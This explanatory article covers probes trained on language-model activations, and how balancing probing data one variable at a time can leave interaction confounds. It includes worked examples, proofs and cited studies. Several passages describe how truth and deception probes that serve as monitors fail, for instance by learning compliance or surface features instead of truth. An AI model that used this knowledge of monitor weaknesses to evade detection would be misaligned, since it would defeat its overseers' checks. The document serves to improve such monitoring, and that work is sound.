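# Marginal versus Joint Stratification and Interaction Confounds in Probing Data

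## Probes, labels and the variables that can mislead them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to detect some property of the text the model is processing, such as whether a statement is true. That property is the probe's label. Training examples also differ in other variables, such as topic, length and whether they contain the word "not". If one of these variables correlates with the label, a probe can score well by detecting that variable instead. Dataset builders guard against this by stratifying, or splitting the examples into groups and balancing the label within each group. Marginal stratification does this for one variable at a time, while joint stratification does it for every combination of variables, which takes more data. Marginal stratification can leave an interaction confound, a combination of variables that predicts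 the label although no single variable does.

This matters in practice because developers increasingly use probes to monitor deployed models. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, points out that a linear probe on one layer needs almost no compute to run and can be trained on tens to hundreds of labelled examples. Such a probe might flag high-stakes conversations or replies that could lead to injury. If it actually tracks topic or length, it will fail when the traffic changes, and its score on the original data won't reveal the problem beforehand.

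### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The vector starts as the token's embedding, a fixed representation of that token on its own. Each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it back in, so the residual stream at any point is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A probe reads the activations, which are the values of the residual stream for a particular text at a particular layer.

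Layers also move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the end of a sentence can reflect the whole sentence. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for where LLaMA-2-13B stores whether a statement is true. They saved the activations from a prompt ending in a true statement, then ran the model on a nearly identical prompt ending in a false one, swapping in the saved vectors one at a time. Swaps at the statement's last word and at the full stop after it shifted the model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE". Marks and Tegmark therefore took their probe inputs for that model from the full stop, at layer 15.

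*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer toy model to offer one explanation of why a model would keep track of truth. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, so separating true from false helps predict the text that follows.

### Training and scoring a linear probe

Write **x** for the activation vector of one statement and *y* for its label, 1 if true and 0 if false. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of **x** and turns it into a probability:

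*p* = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The weights **w** define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a statement's activation lies along it. Logistic regression is the usual way to find **w** and *b*. It minimises the average of −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], a penalty that grows as the probe gives more probability to the wrong answer.

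The difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call the mass-mean probe, is simpler and needs no search. Its direction is **w** = **μ**⁺ − **μ**⁻, where **μ**⁺ is the mean activation of the true statements and **μ**⁻ is the mean activation of the false ones. This direction can differ from the one logistic regression finds if truth has a direction in the activations and an unrelated feature has another, not quite at right angles to it. Logistic regression then tilts its weights away from the unrelated feature, because the tilt separates the training examples better, and the resulting direction is no longer the direction of truth. The difference of means has no such tilt as long as the unrelated feature varies independently of the label. Multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the activations within each class adds this tilt and gives linear discriminant analysis.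 In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, the difference of means classified about as accurately as logistic regression. All three methods remain in use, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares them as detectors of truth.

The builder must also choose which layer to probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used the earliest layer at which the probe did best on held-out data. For most of the paper's probes, that layer was in the middle of the model.

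Probing studies commonly report two measures of success, accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly. It depends on where the builder sets the cut-off between "true" and "false", and it can be misleadingly high when one label dominates. For example, if 90 of 100 test statements are false, a probe that always answers "false" has an accuracy of 0.9. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids both problems. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means perfect inversion. A probe with an AUROC close to 0 still separates the two classes but ranks them the wrong way round, typically because it relies on something whose relation to the label flipped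 between training and test. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that even a good score has no fixed meaning until one knows how well simple properties of the input already predict the label.

### A small dataset with a confound in it

The eight statements below follow two templates that Marks and Tegmark used, one about city locations and one about Spanish words. Half of the statements have a subordinate clause added to make them longer.

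| Statement | Topic | Polarity | Length | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Lyon is in France. | geography | affirmative | short | true |
| The city of Nairobi, which has several million inhabitants, is in Peru. | geography | affirmative | long | false |
| The city of Osaka is not in Chile. | geography | negated | short | true |
| The city of Toronto, which lies on Lake Ontario, is not in Egypt. | geography | negated | long | true |
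| The Spanish word "perro" means "window". | Spanish | affirmative | short | false |
| The Spanish word "leche", which appears on many shopping lists, means "milk". | Spanish | affirmative | long | true |
| The Spanish word "libro" does not mean "book". | Spanish | negated | short | false |
| The Spanish word "mano", which ends in the letter o, does not mean "hand". | Spanish | negated | long | false |

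Topic, polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated) and length are covariates, meaning recorded properties of an example other than its label. Half of the statements are true, including half of the negated ones and half of the short ones. But three of the four geography statements are true, compared with one of the four about Spanish, so a classifier given only the topic reaches an accuracy and AUROC of 0.75. A covariate that is correlated with the label, as topic is here, is a confound.

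The difference-of-means recipe shows how the confound gets into the probe. Assume that every true statement adds a vector **v** to the activations, that every geography statement adds a vector **t**, and that polarity and length add vectors of their own. The share of geography is 3/4 among the true statements and 1/4 among the false ones, and therefore

**μ**⁺ − **μ**⁻ = **v** + (3/4 − 1/4) **t** = **v** + ½ **t**.

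Polarity and length cancel because each is equally common under both labels, but half of the topic vector **t** ends up in the probe. The harm depends on how strongly the model represents topic. If **v** and **t** are at right angles and **t** is more than about 1.4 times as long as **v**, topic moves the score more than truth does, and the probe will rank a false statement about a city above a true statement about a Spanish word.

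A real dataset can acquire such a confound unintentionally. Marks and Tegmark built their statements about city locations from a list of the world's cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, many of which are Chinese. Each city went into one true statement and one false one. If 25 in every 100 cities were Chinese and the false countries were drawn evenly from a list of 50, then 25 true statements would end in "China" against one or two false ones, and a probe could mark almost all of them correctly by detecting the word. Marks and Tegmark avoided this by drawing each false country with a probability equal to its frequency among the true statements. With the same numbers, about 19 false statements would end in "China" (fewer than 25, since a Chinese city needs some other country to make its statement false), so the word would lose most of its value as a clue to truth. The precaution was worthwhile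 because, when they read activations at a statement's last word instead of at the full stop, they sometimes found that the main axes of variation grouped statements by that word, with a cluster for those ending in "China" whether true or false.

Polarity and length also confound published benchmarks. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on six surface features of an answer, including its negation and word counts. The classifier used no language model and had no access to the question. On TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, it told correct from incorrect answers with an accuracy of 0.689, and removing the negation count hurt its performance more than removing any other feature. Some of negation's predictive value is legitimate, because a denial is often the right reply to a misconception.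 The length difference in HaluEval, a collection of accurate and invented answers, is harder to justify. Its invented answers average 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3, and the six features separate them with an AUROC of 0.973. A probe that did as well on HaluEval might have learned to detect either invention or length. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a similar problem with topic, finding that probes for language learners' proficiency tend to overfit to the topic and language of the texts.

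Von Klinski and colleagues took linear probes for truth and deception from earlier work and tested them on data in which the usual link between truth and obedience is reversed. For example, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, and the probe must rank a correct answer without brackets above a wrong answer with them. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, seven of them between 0.03 and 0.17. The probe with the largest training set, 129,776 responses, had the lowest score, 0.032, so a large training set did not prevent the problem. The one probe that scored above 0.5 reached 0.956, but it ranked answers backwards on some of the other tests. The test sets are deliberately extreme and don't show how often truth and obedience diverge in ordinary use. They do show that most of these probes had learned to detect something close to compliance,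 along with or instead of truth.

### The usual repair

The standard remedy is to balance the label within each value of each covariate, one covariate at a time. A dataset builder first ensures that half of the statements on each topic are true, then half of the affirmative and half of the negated statements, then half of those in each length band. The builder can discard examples with the over-represented label, write new ones with the other label, or collect the data in pairs. Checkervarty, for example, tests probes for harmful replies mostly on data that pairs each prompt with one harmful and one harmless reply, so a probe that relies on the prompt's topic performs at chance.

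In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) balanced a large dataset by discarding examples. The dataset contains 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, which they call families, and is used to train probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. In some families, the honest and deceptive examples differed in the number of messages and the length of the final reply. Within each family, they sorted the conversations into bins by message count and removed examples of the over-represented label until the deceptive share of every bin was within 0.06 of the family's overall share. They did the same for each tenth of the range of reply lengths. After drawing the final sample, they checked both covariates again, since a fresh draw can upset the balance, and removed nearly 3,000 more conversations. Because both passes run within each family, the procedure balances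 the labels across combinations of source and length, but not across combinations of message count and length.

Replacing two of the eight statements in the table fixes the imbalance. "The city of Lyon is in France" becomes "The city of Lyon is in Mexico", which is false, and the statement about "perro" now correctly translates it as "dog". Two of the four statements on each topic are then true, while polarity and length stay as balanced as before. The score of a classifier that sees only the topic column falls to 0.5. In the difference of means, the coefficient of **t** becomes 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, leaving only **v**, the truth direction.

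That calculation, however, used one vector for topic and another for polarity, with none for their combination. In the repaired table, both negated statements about geography are true and both negated statements about Spanish are false, though each column passes every check on its own. What could a linear probe do with this pattern?

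## Balance on each variable and balance on every combination

The affirmative statements in the repaired table show the reverse pattern, so topic and polarity together determine all eight labels even though the table is balanced on each. Balancing one covariate at a time is therefore weaker than balancing every combination, and the gap grows quickly with the number of covariates.

### Two definitions

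Write *Y* for the label and *A*₁, …, *A*ₖ for the covariates. A dataset has marginal balance when

P(*Y* = true | *A*ⱼ = *a*) = ½ for every covariate *j* and every value *a* that occurs.

It has joint balance when

P(*Y* = true | *A*₁ = *a*₁, …, *A*ₖ = *a*ₖ) = ½ for every combination of values that occurs.

Each combination of values, such as "geography, negated, short", is a cell. Joint balance implies marginal balance, because the geography statements are all the geography cells pooled, and pooling evenly split cells gives an even split. Marginal balance does not imply joint balance, because opposite imbalances in two cells can cancel when the cells are pooled.

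Both definitions apply only to the combinations that occur. A dataset with no negated biology statements can still have joint balance, and whether it should include some is a question of coverage. Using ½ as the share of true statements is a convention. Balance requires only that the share in each group equal the share in the whole dataset, which is why Hollinsworth and colleagues could balance each family to its own overall share of deceptive examples.

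Research on language datasets uses a condition similar to the one-variable definition. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a genuine test of language understanding, no single feature of the input should change the probability of the label. For example, the word "amazing" should not by itself reveal whether a film review is positive, since it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. Their features are mostly single words, so the condition amounts to marginal balance over a whole vocabulary. Even this is hard to achieve, and they found a very large number of words that fail the condition in SNLI, a widely used collection of sentence pairs.

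Gardner and colleagues concede that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. In one of their analyses, of whether a phrase such as "with forks" attaches to the verb or to the noun, each feature is a verb paired with a preposition. The choice is also open in probing, where a dataset builder who merges topic and polarity into one covariate with four values, and then balances on it, has jointly balanced the original two. A claim of marginal balance therefore means little without the list of variables. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) points out that a dataset balanced on every word can be unbalanced on pairs of words.

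### Four hundred statements

Take 400 statements, 100 in each of four cells, and label them in two different ways.

| Cell | Statements | True in the 100/0 dataset | True in the 70/30 dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| geography, affirmative | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| geography, negated | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| biology, affirmative | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| biology, negated | 100 | 100 | 70 |

Both datasets have marginal balance, with 100 true statements among the 200 in each category (geography, biology, affirmative and negated). A builder who checks one variable at a time will find nothing wrong.

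Information theory gives a way to measure what the check misses. The uncertainty of a label that is true with probability *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*),

which equals one bit when *p* = ½ and zero when the label is certain. The mutual information between the label and a covariate is the amount by which knowing the covariate reduces that uncertainty, on average. In the 100/0 dataset, topic gives 0 bits, because the label is still evenly split once the topic is known. Polarity also gives 0 bits. Topic and polarity together give 1 bit, which is everything there is to know about the label.

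The 70/30 dataset has the same problem in a milder form, and one that is more likely to arise by accident. The best classifier that sees only the two covariates labels affirmative geography statements and negated biology statements "true" and the rest "false". It gets 280 of the 400 right, so its accuracy is 70 per cent, and its AUROC is also 0.70. Together the two covariates carry 1 − *H*(0.7), or about 0.12 bits, of information about the label.

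That figure looks small next to an accuracy of 70 per cent because the two measures grow at different rates. Accuracy above chance rises in proportion to the imbalance in each cell, while the information rises roughly with its square, so a 60/40 split would give 60 per cent accuracy and only 0.03 bits. Chance would also rarely produce the 70/30 pattern. If a coin toss decided every label, the number of true statements in a cell of 100 would have a standard deviation of 5, so counts of 70 and 30 lie four standard deviations from the expected 50.

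The classifier in this calculation looks up the majority label of each cell. No weighted sum of topic and polarity reproduces the pattern, so whether a linear probe can do the same depends on what else the model's activations contain.

### The general condition

The two-covariate case is easier to extend if every variable takes the values +1 and −1. Let *y* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, *a* be +1 for geography and −1 for biology, and *b* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In the 100/0 dataset, *y* = *ab* for every statement, so the average of *yab* is 1, while the averages of *y*, *ya* and *yb* are zero. In the 70/30 dataset, *yab* is +1 for 280 statements and −1 for 120, so its average is 0.4, and the other three averages are still zero.

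Now take *k* covariates *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ, each coded as +1 or −1. For any subset *S* of them, let *x*_S be the product of the covariates in *S*, and let the product over the empty subset be 1. Write *m*(*S*) for the average of *y* · *x*_S over the dataset. Then

the dataset has joint balance exactly when *m*(*S*) = 0 for every subset *S*, including the empty one.

For the proof, let *g*(*c*) be the surplus in cell *c*, meaning the number of true statements minus the number of false ones, divided by the size of the dataset. Joint balance means that *g* is zero in every cell. Since *x*_S is constant within a cell, *m*(*S*) is the sum of *g*(*c*) · *x*_S(*c*) over all cells, so joint balance makes every *m*(*S*) zero. The other direction requires recovering the surpluses from the averages. For two cells *c* and *c*′, the sum of *x*_S(*c*) · *x*_S(*c*′) over all subsets factorises into

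(1 + *c*₁*c*′₁)(1 + *c*₂*c*′₂) … (1 + *c*ₖ*c*′ₖ).

If the cells are the same, every factor is 2 and the product is 2ᵏ. If they differ in even one covariate, that factor is 0 and so is the product. It follows that

*g*(*c*) = 2⁻ᵏ Σ_S *m*(*S*) · *x*_S(*c*),

and if every *m*(*S*) is zero then so is every surplus. The argument doesn't need cells of equal size, and an empty cell causes no trouble, because its surplus is zero anyway. Mathematicians will recognise the formula as the Fourier expansion of a function on binary inputs.

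The condition for the empty subset is that the classes are even. Once they are, balance on a single covariate *x*ⱼ means that *m*({*x*ⱼ}) = 0. Marginal balance therefore settles *k* of the 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty subsets and leaves the other 2ᵏ − 1 − *k* unconstrained. That leaves one condition with two covariates, four with three covariates (topic with polarity, topic with length, polarity with length, and all three together), and 1,013 with ten.

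Checking pairs as well as single covariates can still miss a confound. Suppose a third covariate *c* codes length, all eight cells are the same size, and *y* = *abc*. The dataset is then balanced on each covariate and each pair, but the three covariates together determine the label.

For two covariates with marginal balance, the only average in the formula that can differ from zero is *m*({*a*, *b*}), so the surplus in each cell is ¼ · *m*({*a*, *b*}) · *ab*. XOR (or its complement) is therefore the only pattern that marginal balance can leave behind. The surplus has the same size in all four cells however unequal the cells are, so the smallest cell has the most lopsided labels. For example, a dataset might have 150 affirmative geography statements of which 95 are true, 100 negated geography statements of which 30 are true, 100 affirmative biology statements of which 30 are true, and 50 negated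 biology statements of which 45 are true. The labels are still balanced on each covariate, and a classifier that uses both covariates still gets 70 per cent, but 90 per cent of the statements in the smallest cell are true.

No real dataset will meet all the conditions exactly. If coin tosses decided the labels of *n* statements, each *m*(*S*) would have a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, which is 0.05 for 400 statements. With ten covariates, about 46 of the 1,013 remaining averages would then be more than 0.1 from zero by chance. The 0.4 in the 70/30 dataset is eight standard deviations from zero. Covariates with more than two values need more than one number per subset, and the number of cells is the product of the number of values each covariate can take. The cell-by-cell definition stays the same.

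### Why reweighting one covariate at a time cannot help

If topic predicts the label, weighting each statement in training can have the same effect as discarding statements or writing new ones. The standard method for finding such weights is iterative proportional fitting, which pollsters call raking. *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables* (Fienberg, 1970) traces the method to a 1940 paper by Deming and Stephan.

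The procedure first gives every statement a weight of 1. It then adds up the weights for each combination of label and topic, and multiplies each statement's weight by the target total for its combination divided by the current total. Next it does the same for each combination of label and polarity. Correcting polarity usually shifts the topic totals slightly, so the procedure repeats both steps until both sets of totals match their targets.

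Suppose the builder of the 70/30 dataset adds 100 true statements about geography, 70 affirmative and 30 negated. Geography now has 200 true statements and 100 false ones. Halving the weight of every true geography statement restores the balance on topic and, in this case, on polarity too. The weighted dataset has the same proportions as the original, so a classifier that sees both topic and polarity still gets 70 per cent accuracy.

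This is not an accident of the numbers. The odds ratio compares how likely something is in two groups: it is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other. Among affirmative statements in the 70/30 dataset, the odds of being true are 70 to 30 for geography and 30 to 70 for biology, which gives an odds ratio of 49/9, or about 5.4. Among negated statements it is 9/49, or about 0.18. Dividing the one by the other gives the three-way odds ratio, (49/9)² ≈ 29.6. Written with cell counts, it is

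ω = (*T*_GA · *T*_BN · *F*_GN · *F*_BA) / (*F*_GA · *F*_BN · *T*_GN · *T*_BA),

where *T* and *F* count true and false statements, G and B stand for geography and biology, and A and N stand for affirmative and negated.

Rescaling the rows and columns of a table changes its margins, meaning its row and column totals, but not its odds ratios. Perrone, Fontana and Rapallo (2024), in *Multi-way contingency tables with uniform margins*, illustrate this with an old table of smallpox patients in Sheffield, where vaccination and recovery have an odds ratio of 19.47. They rescale the table so that half of the patients are vaccinated and half recover. The odds ratio is still 19.47, and about 82 per cent of the vaccinated recover, against 18 per cent of the unvaccinated.

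The same holds for three variables. Each correction to the label-by-topic table multiplies all the true geography statements by one factor. That factor cancels in ω because it appears once in the numerator, in *T*_GA, and once in the denominator, in *T*_GN. Every other factor that depends only on label and topic, or only on label and polarity, also cancels. The 500 statements above therefore have ω = 29.6 both before and after the reweighting. A jointly balanced dataset has even odds in every cell, which makes ω = 1, and this kind of reweighting cannot change ω from 29.6 to 1.

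Statisticians have long known this property and usually consider it an advantage, since it lets them update an old table to match new totals without losing its structure. Barthélemy and Suesse (2018) note in *mipfp*, a paper on software for the procedure, that it preserves the odds ratios of the initial table, and the documentation of the statistics package SAS describes the result as keeping any higher-order interactions. The general reason follows from a formula in Pritchard and Miller's *Advances in Population Synthesis*, in which the logarithm of the ratio of a fitted count to its starting count is a sum of terms, with one set of terms for each table fitted. Fitting only two-way tables produces no term that depends on all three variables at once.

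Rudas and Bergsma (2023), in *Marginal Models*, explain that an odds ratio among several variables can take any value, whatever the tables for smaller sets of those variables look like. A dataset that is perfectly balanced on topic and on polarity can therefore have ω = 1, ω = 29.6 or ω = 1,000, so this balance is no evidence that the interaction is small.

Reweighting produces joint balance when there is no interaction to begin with. If ω = 1 and no cell is empty, the log odds of "true" in each cell are α + β*a* + γ*b*. Marginal balance makes the sum of *g* · (α + β*a* + γ*b*) over the four cells equal to zero. But a cell's surplus *g* has the same sign as its log odds, so none of the four terms can be negative. All of them must therefore be zero, which means every cell is evenly split. With two binary covariates, then, balancing them one at a time produces joint balance if and only if ω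 starts at 1.

Reweighting to balance each variable separately can reduce a skew in one cell while introducing skews in the others. Gardner and colleagues model a careless data collector as someone who draws statements from a balanced source and rejects those that have a certain feature and a certain label with probability *r*, which raises the other label's share among statements with that feature to 1/(2 − *r*). Suppose the collector rejects false affirmative geography statements in this way, with *r* = 4/7. That cell ends up 70 per cent true, and the other three are still evenly split. If each cell has 100 statements, reweighting until true and false are balanced within each topic and each polarity leaves affirmative geography and negated biology about 55 per cent true and the other two cells about 45 per cent true.

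Weights set cell by cell have no such limit. In the 70/30 dataset, a weight of 3/7 on the majority label in each cell balances the labels within every cell, which achieves joint balance. This method requires both labels in every occupied cell. The 100/0 dataset has no false affirmative statements about geography, and weights can't change a count of zero, so only new statements can fix it.

Discarding statements at random has the same effect as reweighting, apart from sampling noise. Removing a random half of the true geography statements from the 500 above leaves roughly 70 affirmative and 30 negated. Hollinsworth and colleagues' separate passes over message counts and reply lengths have this structure. If their removals within each bin were random, a combination of the two covariates that predicted deception before the passes would have remained largely predictive afterward.

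Pollsters accept this limitation because they often know how many people in the population are women and how many are over 65, but not how many are women over 65. *balance* (2023), a paper on a software package for survey weighting, gives this reason and adds that raking avoids overfitting to small cells. It advises against raking weights for anyone who wants conclusions about a subgroup, and *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) warns that raking may leave higher-order interactions unbalanced. The pollsters' reason mostly does not apply to probes, because a probe builder can count the statements in every cell. Small cells are the only remaining reason to accept the limitation.

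### Neighbouring ideas

Probability theory makes a similar distinction, since three variables can be independent two at a time (pairwise independence) without being independent all together (mutual independence). The standard example, which textbooks credit to Sergei Bernstein, is a tetrahedron with one red face, one green face, one blue face and one face that has all three colours. After a fair throw, each colour is on the bottom face with probability ½ and each pair of colours with probability ¼, as pairwise independence requires. But all three colours are also there with probability ¼, where mutual independence would require ⅛. If red stands for true, green for geography and blue for affirmative, the four faces are the four cells of the 100/0 dataset. Marginal balance is still a weaker condition than pairwise independence, and joint balance a weaker one than mutual independence, because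 balance restricts only how the covariates relate to the label, not how they relate to each other. For example, a dataset can have joint balance even if most of its negated statements are about geography.

Simpson's paradox also involves an association that changes when groups are pooled, but it depends on a correlation between the covariates. Perrone and colleagues use a textbook table, with artificial numbers, in which two clinics each give some patients drug A and others drug B. In one clinic 60 per cent of patients on either drug get better, and in the other 20 per cent do. Pooled, drug A succeeds for 20 of 40 patients and drug B for 20 of 60, so A looks better, but only because the clinic with the better results uses it more. In more extreme cases, pooling reverses an association that holds in every group. The covariates in the 70/30 dataset are uncorrelated. Being about geography raises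 the share of true statements by 40 points among affirmative statements and lowers it by 40 points among negated ones, and these effects cancel in the pooled data because the two groups are the same size. Balancing the outcome within each clinic would balance it in every cell of the clinic table, because that table has a three-way odds ratio of 1, but the same remedy would not work for the 70/30 dataset.

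The most closely related work is on fair classifiers. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a classifier that gives a positive result to black men and white women and to nobody else. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, half of the men, half of the women, half of the black people and half of the white people get a positive result, but no black woman does. This is the 100/0 dataset with race in place of topic, gender in place of polarity and a positive result in place of "true", except that fairness research tries to balance a classifier's output, while probing tries to balance the label in the data. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real datasets, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports that later experiments also found them after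 reweighting. Kearns and colleagues also prove that searching a rich class of subgroups for a violation is computationally equivalent to learning to predict from the attributes that define the subgroups, which is hard in the worst case but often feasible with ordinary learning methods. They note that fairness for every conceivable subgroup is impossible to demand, since any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies. Joint balance has the same limit, because the true statements are themselves a group and no dataset can be balanced on that group, so whoever builds the dataset has to decide which covariates to balance.

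## How a linear probe can use a combination, and the evidence that language models allow it

As before, topic *a* and polarity *b* each take the values +1 and −1, so the four cells of the 100/0 dataset lie at the corners of a square. The true statements are on one diagonal, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the false ones are on the other, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe that received only *a* and *b* would have to separate the two diagonals with a straight line.

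### Four corners and a straight line

No line can separate the true corners from the false ones. Suppose that *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c* were positive at both true corners and negative at both false ones. Its values at the two true corners add up to 2*c* because the other terms cancel, and the same holds for the two false corners. So *c* would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

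A line can at best separate one cell from the other three. For example, a rule that answers "true" only for affirmative geography statements classifies three cells correctly and gets negated biology wrong. If the cells are equal in size, its accuracy is 75 per cent. If they are unequal, the line can be placed so that it misclassifies only the smallest cell, which raises accuracy to 90 per cent when that cell holds a tenth of the data. On the 70/30 dataset, the same rule is 60 per cent accurate, ten points below predicting each cell's majority label.

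Seventy-five per cent is the baseline for every experiment below that probes for the XOR of two evenly split features. A probe that scores at or below it may have access only to the separate features, not to their combination.

Ordinary training doesn't reach this ceiling. Any weighted sum of *a* and *b* has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the square. Diagonally opposite corners have the same label, so for every true-false pair that the sum ranks correctly, it ranks the pair of opposite corners wrongly. More generally, *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that when two classes have the same mean, no linear predictor can achieve a lower average penalty than a constant for any convex penalty, including logistic regression's. When the means differ, some linear predictor does better than a constant under logistic regression's penalty.

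One half of the proof shows that if the classes have the same mean, no linear predictor does better than a constant. Under a convex penalty, replacing each example's score with the average score of its class never raises the average penalty. For a linear predictor, that average is the score of the class mean, so when the means coincide, every example gets the same score, as it would from a constant predictor. On the square, both diagonals have their mean at the centre, so logistic regression sets both weights to zero.

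Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, checked this on synthetic data. They embedded two features with values ±1 in a 64-dimensional space and trained probes to detect whether the two were equal. A linear probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) was 0.501. A quadratic probe, which can also multiply pairs of coordinates, reached 1.000.

If a model's activations were only the sum of a topic vector, a polarity vector and a truth vector, marginal balance would be enough for a linear probe. The combination of topic and polarity would still predict the label, but the probe could not use it.

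### A further direction

That changes if the activations also vary with the combination. Write the activation of a statement as

**x** = **x**₀ + *y* **v** + *a* **t** + *b* **n** + *ab* **u** + noise,

where *y* is the label in the same coding, **v**, **t** and **n** are the directions for truth, topic and polarity, and the noise is unrelated to the other terms. The new vector is **u**. It multiplies *ab*, which is the XOR of topic and polarity, up to a sign. The square has become a three-dimensional figure with corners at (*a*, *b*, *ab*), and these four points are the corners of a tetrahedron. A plane can separate any of them from the rest, including one diagonal from the other. Without noise, **u** could be arbitrarily short and a linear probe would still read the XOR perfectly.

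A linear probe can read XOR from directions for *a*, *b* and *a* AND *b*, because *a* XOR *b* equals *a* + *b* − 2(*a* AND *b*) when the features take the values 0 and 1. The model therefore does not need a dedicated XOR direction. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a toy network to compute the AND of every pair of its inputs and notes that a different linear readout from the same neurons can compute any other truth table.

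The difference-of-means probe shows how much of **u** gets into a probe for truth. When half of the statements are true, the mean of any quantity over the true statements minus its mean over the false ones is twice the average of *y* times that quantity. Apply this to each term of **x**. Since *y* · *y* is always 1, the truth term contributes 2**v**. Marginal balance makes the averages of *ya* and *yb* zero, so topic and polarity contribute nothing. The average of *yab* is the quantity *m*({*a*, *b*}) from the general condition, *m* for short. Therefore

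**μ**⁺ − **μ**⁻ = 2(**v** + *m* **u**).

Balancing one covariate at a time removes **t** and **n**, as intended, but leaves *m* **u**. The size of this remaining term is *m*, the strength of the association between label and XOR, multiplied by the length of **u**. That length is the combination's salience, or how much the activations vary along its direction. In the 70/30 dataset *m* is 0.4, and in the 100/0 dataset it is 1.

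Salience affects both how much **u** contributes to the probe's direction and how much the XOR moves the score of a new statement. If **v** and **u** are at right angles, truth moves the score in proportion to |**v**|² and the XOR in proportion to *m*|**u**|². In the 70/30 dataset, where *m* = 0.4, the XOR therefore has a tenth of the effect of truth if **u** is half as long as **v**, and 0.4 of the effect if they are equally long. If the model did not represent truth at all at the chosen layer, **v** would be zero and the probe would point along **u**, but it could still classify up to 70 per cent of held-out statements correctly.

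The table shows a case where **v** and **u** are perpendicular unit vectors and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe pointing exactly along **v** would be 84.1 per cent accurate on all three kinds of test data.

| Probe and training data | Test data with the same pattern | Test data with joint balance | Test data with the pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, 70/30 | 84.6% | 80.7% | 76.9% |
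| Linear discriminant analysis, 70/30 | 85.1% | 83.0% | 80.9% |
| Either method, 100/0 | 92.1% | 71.1% | 50.0% |

These are calculations from the formula, and nobody has measured them in a language model. They show that the confound raises the held-out score as long as the test data share the pattern, so an ordinary train/test split does not reveal it. They also show that linear discriminant analysis is less affected by the confound than the difference of means on the 70/30 data. The XOR still varies within each class there, so the method treats part of it as nuisance variation and puts about half as much weight on **u**. If the noise variance were a tenth as large, it would put almost no weight on **u**. In the 100/0 data the XOR never varies within a class, so neither method can discount it.

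Everything now depends on whether real models have a **u** for the covariates in a probing dataset.

### Banana and shed

The claim that they do came out of an argument about a different kind of probe. Contrast-consistent search is a method for finding a model's knowledge without labels. It turns each question into two prompts, one ending in "yes" and one in "no" (or "positive" and "negative"), and trains a linear probe so that its probabilities for the two add up to 1 and are not both near one half. With *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ for the two probabilities, the loss for one question is

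[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min{*p*⁺, *p*⁻}².

The method assumes that few features other than truth behave this way. Before training, it subtracts the mean of the "yes" activations from the "yes" set and the mean of the "no" activations from the "no" set, then rescales both sets, so that the probe cannot simply detect the final word.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property *h* of the questions, however arbitrary, coded 1 or 0, a probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has zero loss because both terms are zero, and the method's final answer for each question is then *h*. They also proved that, for a symmetrised version of the loss, an XOR can transform any probe into one with the same loss whose answers match any chosen property. The theorems show that such probes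 exist as functions, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them.

Their experiments tested whether training finds them. In one, they wrote a pair of prompts asking for the sentiment of each of a set of IMDb film reviews. They appended "Banana" to both prompts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to both for the other half. They read activations from layer 30 of Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, and trained with 50 random seeds. On the unmodified prompts, contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods recovered the sentiment well. On the modified prompts, accuracy for sentiment fell to 50 per cent. Principal component analysis and clustering recovered the appended word instead, and contrast-consistent search did so with 100 per cent accuracy for a substantial number of seeds.

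A second experiment used a more natural distractor, a sentence stating whether a character called Alice thinks the review is positive or negative. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

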